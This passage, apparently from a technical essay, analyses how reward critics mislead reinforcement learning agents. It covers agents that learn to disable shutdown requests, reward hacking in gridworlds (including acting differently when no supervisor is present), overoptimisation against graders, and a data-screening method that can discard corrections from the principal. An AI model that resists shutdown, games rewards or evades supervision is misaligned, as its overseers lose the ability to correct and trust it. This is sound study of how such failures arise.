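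When a critic predicts hypothetical reward, the relevant data are the cases where the hypothetical situation occurred. For example, a critic may have seen a million steps of ordinary behaviour but only a few hundred refusals of shutdown requests. The number of refusals seems a better guide to how far an agent should optimise the critic's predictions about refusal.

### Learning from a moving estimate

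An action-value depends on the policy the agent follows afterwards, and training changes that policy. In the earlier example with two doors, door A is always worth 5, but door B is worth 4.5 while the agent pulls levers at random and 9 once it has learned to pull the good one. The critic has to revise its prediction for door B even though the environment has not changed.

The critic also learns from its own predictions for later states, which is called *bootstrapping*. If the prediction for the next state is the highest of several noisy estimates, it tends to be too high, and the error passes back to the earlier state. With ten equally good actions, errors with a standard deviation of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the highest estimate is too high by about 1.54 on average, so one step passes back 0.95 × 1.54 = 1.46. If this happened at every step of an endless task, the overestimate would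 approach 1.46 / (1 − 0.95), or about 29, which is more than the direct path to the gridworld's target is worth.

Bootstrapping can also make predictions grow without limit when the training data come from a policy other than the one the critic is evaluating. In a standard textbook example, state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 ends the episode, and there is never any reward, so both states are worth zero. The critic has one adjustable number, w, and predicts w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. Suppose w starts at 1, the discount factor is 0.95, and the learning rate is 0.1.

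- Learning from a step out of state 1 moves w towards 0.95 × 2w = 1.9w, which multiplies w by 1.09.
- Learning from a step out of state 2 moves the prediction towards zero, which multiplies w by 0.6.

If the data contain both kinds of step equally often, each pair of updates multiplies w by 0.65, and the predictions shrink to the correct value of zero. If the data come from an older policy that always stopped on reaching state 2, they contain no steps out of state 2, and after 100 updates from state 1, w is about 5,500.

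Hudson's critic meets all the conditions that can cause this failure. It is a neural network, so changing one prediction changes others. It learns partly from its own estimates, and it predicts what would happen if the agent refused updates while learning mostly from an agent that accepts them. These conditions don't always cause divergence, and Hudson's gridworld agents trained successfully, but the critic's predictions depended heavily on bootstrapping. In the fruit-picking experiment, Hudson ended each training episode after eight steps and used the critic's estimate for the reward that would have followed. With a steady supply of fruit, that estimate would make up 0.95⁸, or about 66%, of the return.

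A common way to steady the training is to bootstrap from a slowly updated copy of the critic, called a *target network*. In the gridworlds of *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026), each update moved the copy 0.5% of the way towards the current critic. At that rate, the copy takes about 140 updates to close half the gap, so the critic learns from estimates that describe a slightly outdated policy. A slow copy can also delay divergence without preventing it. If the copy in the textbook example stays fixed at w = 1, the critic settles at 1.9. Refreshing the copy then moves the critic to 3.61, and the value keeps growing with each refresh.

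A completely frozen critic can't diverge, but it also can't adjust its predictions as the policy changes. If the principal freezes the critic while the agent still pulls levers at random, the critic will always rate door A higher, and an agent trained on its predictions won't learn to use door B.

### Retraining on data that the predictions have changed

Suppose a laboratory gives a project computing time in proportion to the project's predicted reward θ, and extra computing time raises the actual reward to 1 + εθ, where ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. After each round, the laboratory sets the prediction equal to the reward it just observed.

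| Round | Prediction when ε = 0.5 | Prediction when ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 8.125 |
| Eventually | **2** | grows without limit |

With ε = 0.5, a prediction of 2 produces a reward of 2, so further retraining changes nothing. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such a prediction *performatively stable*. They prove that retraining converges to a single stable prediction if ε, which measures how strongly outcomes respond to the prediction, is smaller than γ/β. γ measures how sharply the loss curves, and β limits how fast its slope can change as the prediction or the data change. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1, and each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable prediction by ε.

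A stable prediction may not exist. In another of their examples, which works like the earlier epidemic forecast, retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest expected loss after accounting for its own effect on the outcome. In the laboratory example, the stable prediction of 2 is also optimal because its error is zero. Stable and optimal predictions can differ when the outcome is uncertain. In the earlier bank example, a 60% forecast of a run was stable, but an 80% forecast had the lowest expected Brier penalty because it made a run more certain. An optimal prediction therefore minimises expected loss, but may not lead to the outcome the principal wants.

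*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable predictions can be far from optimal and develops methods for minimising the loss directly. Those methods make sense if the loss covers everything the principal cares about. They are a poor choice for training a reward predictor on accuracy alone, because they would teach it to make outcomes easy to predict.

Conditional predictions can make repeated retraining unnecessary. Suppose the laboratory runs each job on either a small machine, for a reward of 1, or a large machine, for a reward of 3. It sends a fraction θ/4 of its jobs to the large machine, so the average reward is 1 + 0.5θ. Someone who predicts the average has to retrain repeatedly to approach 2, but someone who predicts the reward for each machine separately learns 1 and 3 in the first round, and these stay correct however the laboratory divides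 its jobs.

Theorem 6 of Boeken and colleagues generalises this. A single retraining gives a conditional forecast that is correct, is performatively stable and minimises their measure of inaccuracy, under two conditions. The forecast must not affect the outcome once the action is known, and every action must keep some chance of being taken whatever the forecast. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent the truth.

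Both conditions are hard to meet when an agent is trained on predicted return. Conditioning on the next action isn't enough to meet the first, because the predictions also train the agent's later policy, as in the two-door example. The principal would have to hold that policy fixed or include it in the hypothetical. The second condition fails if training teaches the agent to stop taking an action.

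### When success removes the evidence

Learning from experience corrects a critic's overestimates better than its underestimates. The agent tries actions that the critic overrates, and the results correct those estimates, but it avoids actions that the critic underrates, so those errors can persist. Similarly, a bank that refuses loans to everyone it expects to default never learns who would have repaid.

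If the corrigibility transformation succeeds, the agent accepts every request and so never tests the predictions about refusal. Many training methods store recent steps in a *replay buffer* and discard the oldest when it is full. Opryshko and colleagues used a buffer of 10,000 steps in most of their gridworlds, so the last refusal would disappear after 10,000 more steps. The critic would continue to change as it learned from other data, with nothing to stop its predictions about refusal from changing too.

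When an accepted shutdown cuts a run off three steps from the target, the critic's prediction of 27.4 stands in for the rest. Suppose this prediction drifts down to 20. The estimated value of the direct path becomes

0.9 × 0.95² × 20 + 0.1 × 24.8 = 18.7.

This is below the detour's 20.2, so the agent goes back to disabling requests. Runs with an accepted shutdown can't reveal the error. Runs where no request arrives can help only if the critic generalises from them to runs where one does.

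The principal can set aside part of the buffer for old refusals, but these show how an earlier policy would have continued, so they become less relevant as the agent improves. This is another reason to keep some refusals going in a simulator.

### Pessimism and ensembles

A *pessimistic* estimate is the prediction minus a margin that grows with the predictor's uncertainty. Suppose the critic predicts 24.8 for a familiar path, with an uncertainty of 0.5, and 27 for an unfamiliar one, with an uncertainty of 3. Subtracting the uncertainty gives 24.3 and 24, so the agent takes the familiar path. Pessimism doesn't help with the ten equally uncertain actions, because subtracting the same amount from each leaves their order unchanged.

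Aouad and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Zhu and colleagues that supports the approach. If the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough, a policy trained on a pessimistic reward estimate succeeds, while one trained on an ordinary estimate can fail.

That requirement is a serious problem for hypothetical reward. The critic may have little data on refusals and a lot on runs in which the agent disabled the requests. Suppose its prediction of 24.8 for the direct path therefore has an uncertainty of 5, while its prediction of 20.2 for the detour has almost none. The pessimistic values are then 19.8 and 20.2, so the agent takes the detour, and pessimism has brought back the incentive to block updates. A principal who uses pessimism should first make sure that the critic has about as much evidence about refusal as about runs without requests.

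An *ensemble* combines several predictors. Averaging four critics with independent errors halves the standard deviation of the error, so the overrating with ten equally good actions falls from 1.54 to 0.77. But critics trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. If half of the variance of each critic's error is common to all four, the overrating falls only to 1.22. Some methods use the lowest prediction instead of the average, which combines an ensemble with pessimism.

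Ye and Benton's experiments illustrate that averaging grades doesn't help much when the graders all overrate the same bad story. In one set of runs, they combined the three best of 10 or 20 grading prompts and graded each output several times. This made the scores less noisy, but the models still overoptimised.

### Limits on how far the policy moves

Another approach is to penalise the agent for departing from a trusted policy. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

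A penalty can also be unable to separate good changes from bad ones. Consider three policies:

| Policy | Measured reward | Distance from the trusted policy |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 10 | 0 |
| Intended | 20 | 2 |
| Reward hacking | 100 | 4 |

The intended policy can't score highest under any penalty. It beats the trusted policy only if the penalty is less than 5 per unit of distance, since 20 − 2 × 5 = 10, but it beats reward hacking only if the penalty is more than 40, since 20 − 2 × 40 = 100 − 4 × 40.

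Opryshko and colleagues looked for a workable penalty in four gridworlds, using two measures of distance and two ways of turning learned action-values into policies. In one gridworld, no workable penalty existed in any of ten training runs. In another, one existed in all ten runs with one kind of policy, but in only four or five with the other. They calculated which policy each penalty would favour instead of training agents with the penalty, so the test shows only whether the method could work in principle. The trusted policy was also rather weak. With a better one, there would be less left to improve, so a strict penalty would sacrifice less.

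### Fresh labels on current behaviour

Pessimism and policy limits make an agent more cautious about a flawed target, but new labels can correct the target if they cover the agent's current behaviour. Ye and Benton repeatedly trained a model against its grader, asked an expert to judge the model's latest outputs, and updated the grader by rewriting its instructions or fine-tuning it on the expert's written judgements. The table shows how much of the possible improvement each method achieved. The figures in brackets show the factor by which each method reduced the number of expert judgements needed, compared with training directly on the expert's scores.

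| Update to the grader | Qwen3-8B, stories | Claude Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 39% |
| New grading instructions | up to 35% (50) | about 35% (30) |
| Fine-tuning, less data | about 80% (up to 20) | 100% (10) |
| Fine-tuning, more data | 100% (3) | 100% |

New instructions helped Qwen mainly in the first round and didn't help Haiku at all. Fine-tuning worked much better. The exact figures are uncertain because Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice and used a language model as the expert, but the advantage of fine-tuning is large enough to be convincing.

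For Qwen, they also trained a grader on the expert's numerical scores alone, using as much data as in the table's last row. The model overoptimised against this grader within 200 steps in every round. Each update made the grader agree with the expert again, but only briefly. This is worrying for the use of critics, which usually learn only from numerical returns.

It also helps to catch overoptimisation early, because Ye and Benton found it hard to reverse. When they used new instructions, they checked the model every 50 steps with about 100 expert judgements. A principal training on hypothetical reward could make similar checks by regularly carrying out the hypothetical in a simulator with the current agent, and pause training if the real returns fall while the predictions rise.

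### Screening new data before learning from it

Opryshko and colleagues' method, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), tries to stop harmful data from reaching the critic. The agent first trains on data that contain no reward hacking. It then handles each new *transition* (a record of a state, an action, the reward and the next state) as follows:

1. If the reward is close to what the agent's reward model predicted, the agent adds the transition to its training data.
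2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new transition and one without it.
3. It estimates the return of both resulting policies, using its current reward model and critic without changing either.
4. It keeps the transition only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other. If not, it discards the transition and restarts the episode.

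The return estimate for a run of n steps is

predicted rewards for the n steps, discounted, + γⁿ × (critic's prediction for the final state and action).

In the Box Moving gridworld, the agent should push a box upwards, earning 1 for each push up and losing 1 for each push down. A cell at the bottom gives an unintended reward of 5, and an ordinary agent learns to collect it repeatedly, pushing the box down each time. Under MCVL, the first reward of 5 differs from the predicted reward, so the agent runs the comparison. The copy trained on this transition returns to the bottom cell. The old reward model doesn't yet predict a reward of 5 there, so this copy gets a worse score for pushing the box down, and the agent discards the transition. When the researchers moved the reward of 5 to the top, where collecting it didn't interfere with the task, the agent kept every transition.

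The other tests covered several kinds of hack:

- **Absent Supervisor.** A shortcut crosses a forbidden cell, but the agent loses reward for using it only when a supervisor is present.
- **Tomato Watering.** A bucket makes every tomato look watered.
- **Rocks and Diamonds.** A switch makes worthless rocks earn a large reward.
- **Three simulated robots.** A hidden button or a faulty sensor adds reward the robot has not earned.

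In all seven environments, MCVL agents ended up performing about as well on the true reward as agents trained on it, while ordinary agents learned to hack. Each result is an average over ten runs. Training the three robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

The screening contributes less than these results suggest. The researchers also tested a version without it, in which they froze the reward model after its initial training and let the agent and critic keep learning from its predictions. This did as well as training on the true reward in five of the seven environments. It failed badly in Absent Supervisor, where MCVL succeeded. It also did poorly in Tomato Watering, but MCVL was helped there by a model that could observe which tomatoes were really wet. Absent Supervisor is the only clear evidence for the screening itself. One frozen-model run with a four-legged robot also showed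 severe overoptimisation, with predicted return rising far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed.

Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the estimated return is within ϵ of the true return for both copies, a transition that passes can't make the resulting policy worse by more than 2ϵ. Suppose the reward model is off by at most 0.1 per step, the critic is off by at most 2, and the agent looks 30 steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.95. Then ϵ is 15.7 × 0.1 + 0.215 × 2, or about 2, so a transition that passes could still make the policy worse by up to 4. The guarantee covers one transition at a time, and small losses could add up over many transitions.

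MCVL depends heavily on its initial training. Without any, it did no better than an ordinary agent in Box Moving, but 300 steps were enough for it to succeed in every run. In Absent Supervisor, the screening became less reliable when the gridworld showed ten supervisors instead of one, though this changed only its appearance. MCVL also can't reject a hack that its reward model already scores highly. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent collected bonuses over and over instead of finishing the race. MCVL would not reject this behaviour if its reward model had learned to score the bonuses highly.

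Screening also conflicts with corrigibility. The agent in Hudson's fruit-picking experiment initially values ripe and unripe fruit equally. If its principal supplied data in which unripe fruit earned −1, a copy trained on that data would pick less fruit and score worse by the old estimate, so MCVL would discard the correction. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated estimator can entrench bad preferences. An agent that is supposed to accept updates would therefore need to let data from its principal's agreed channels skip the screening.
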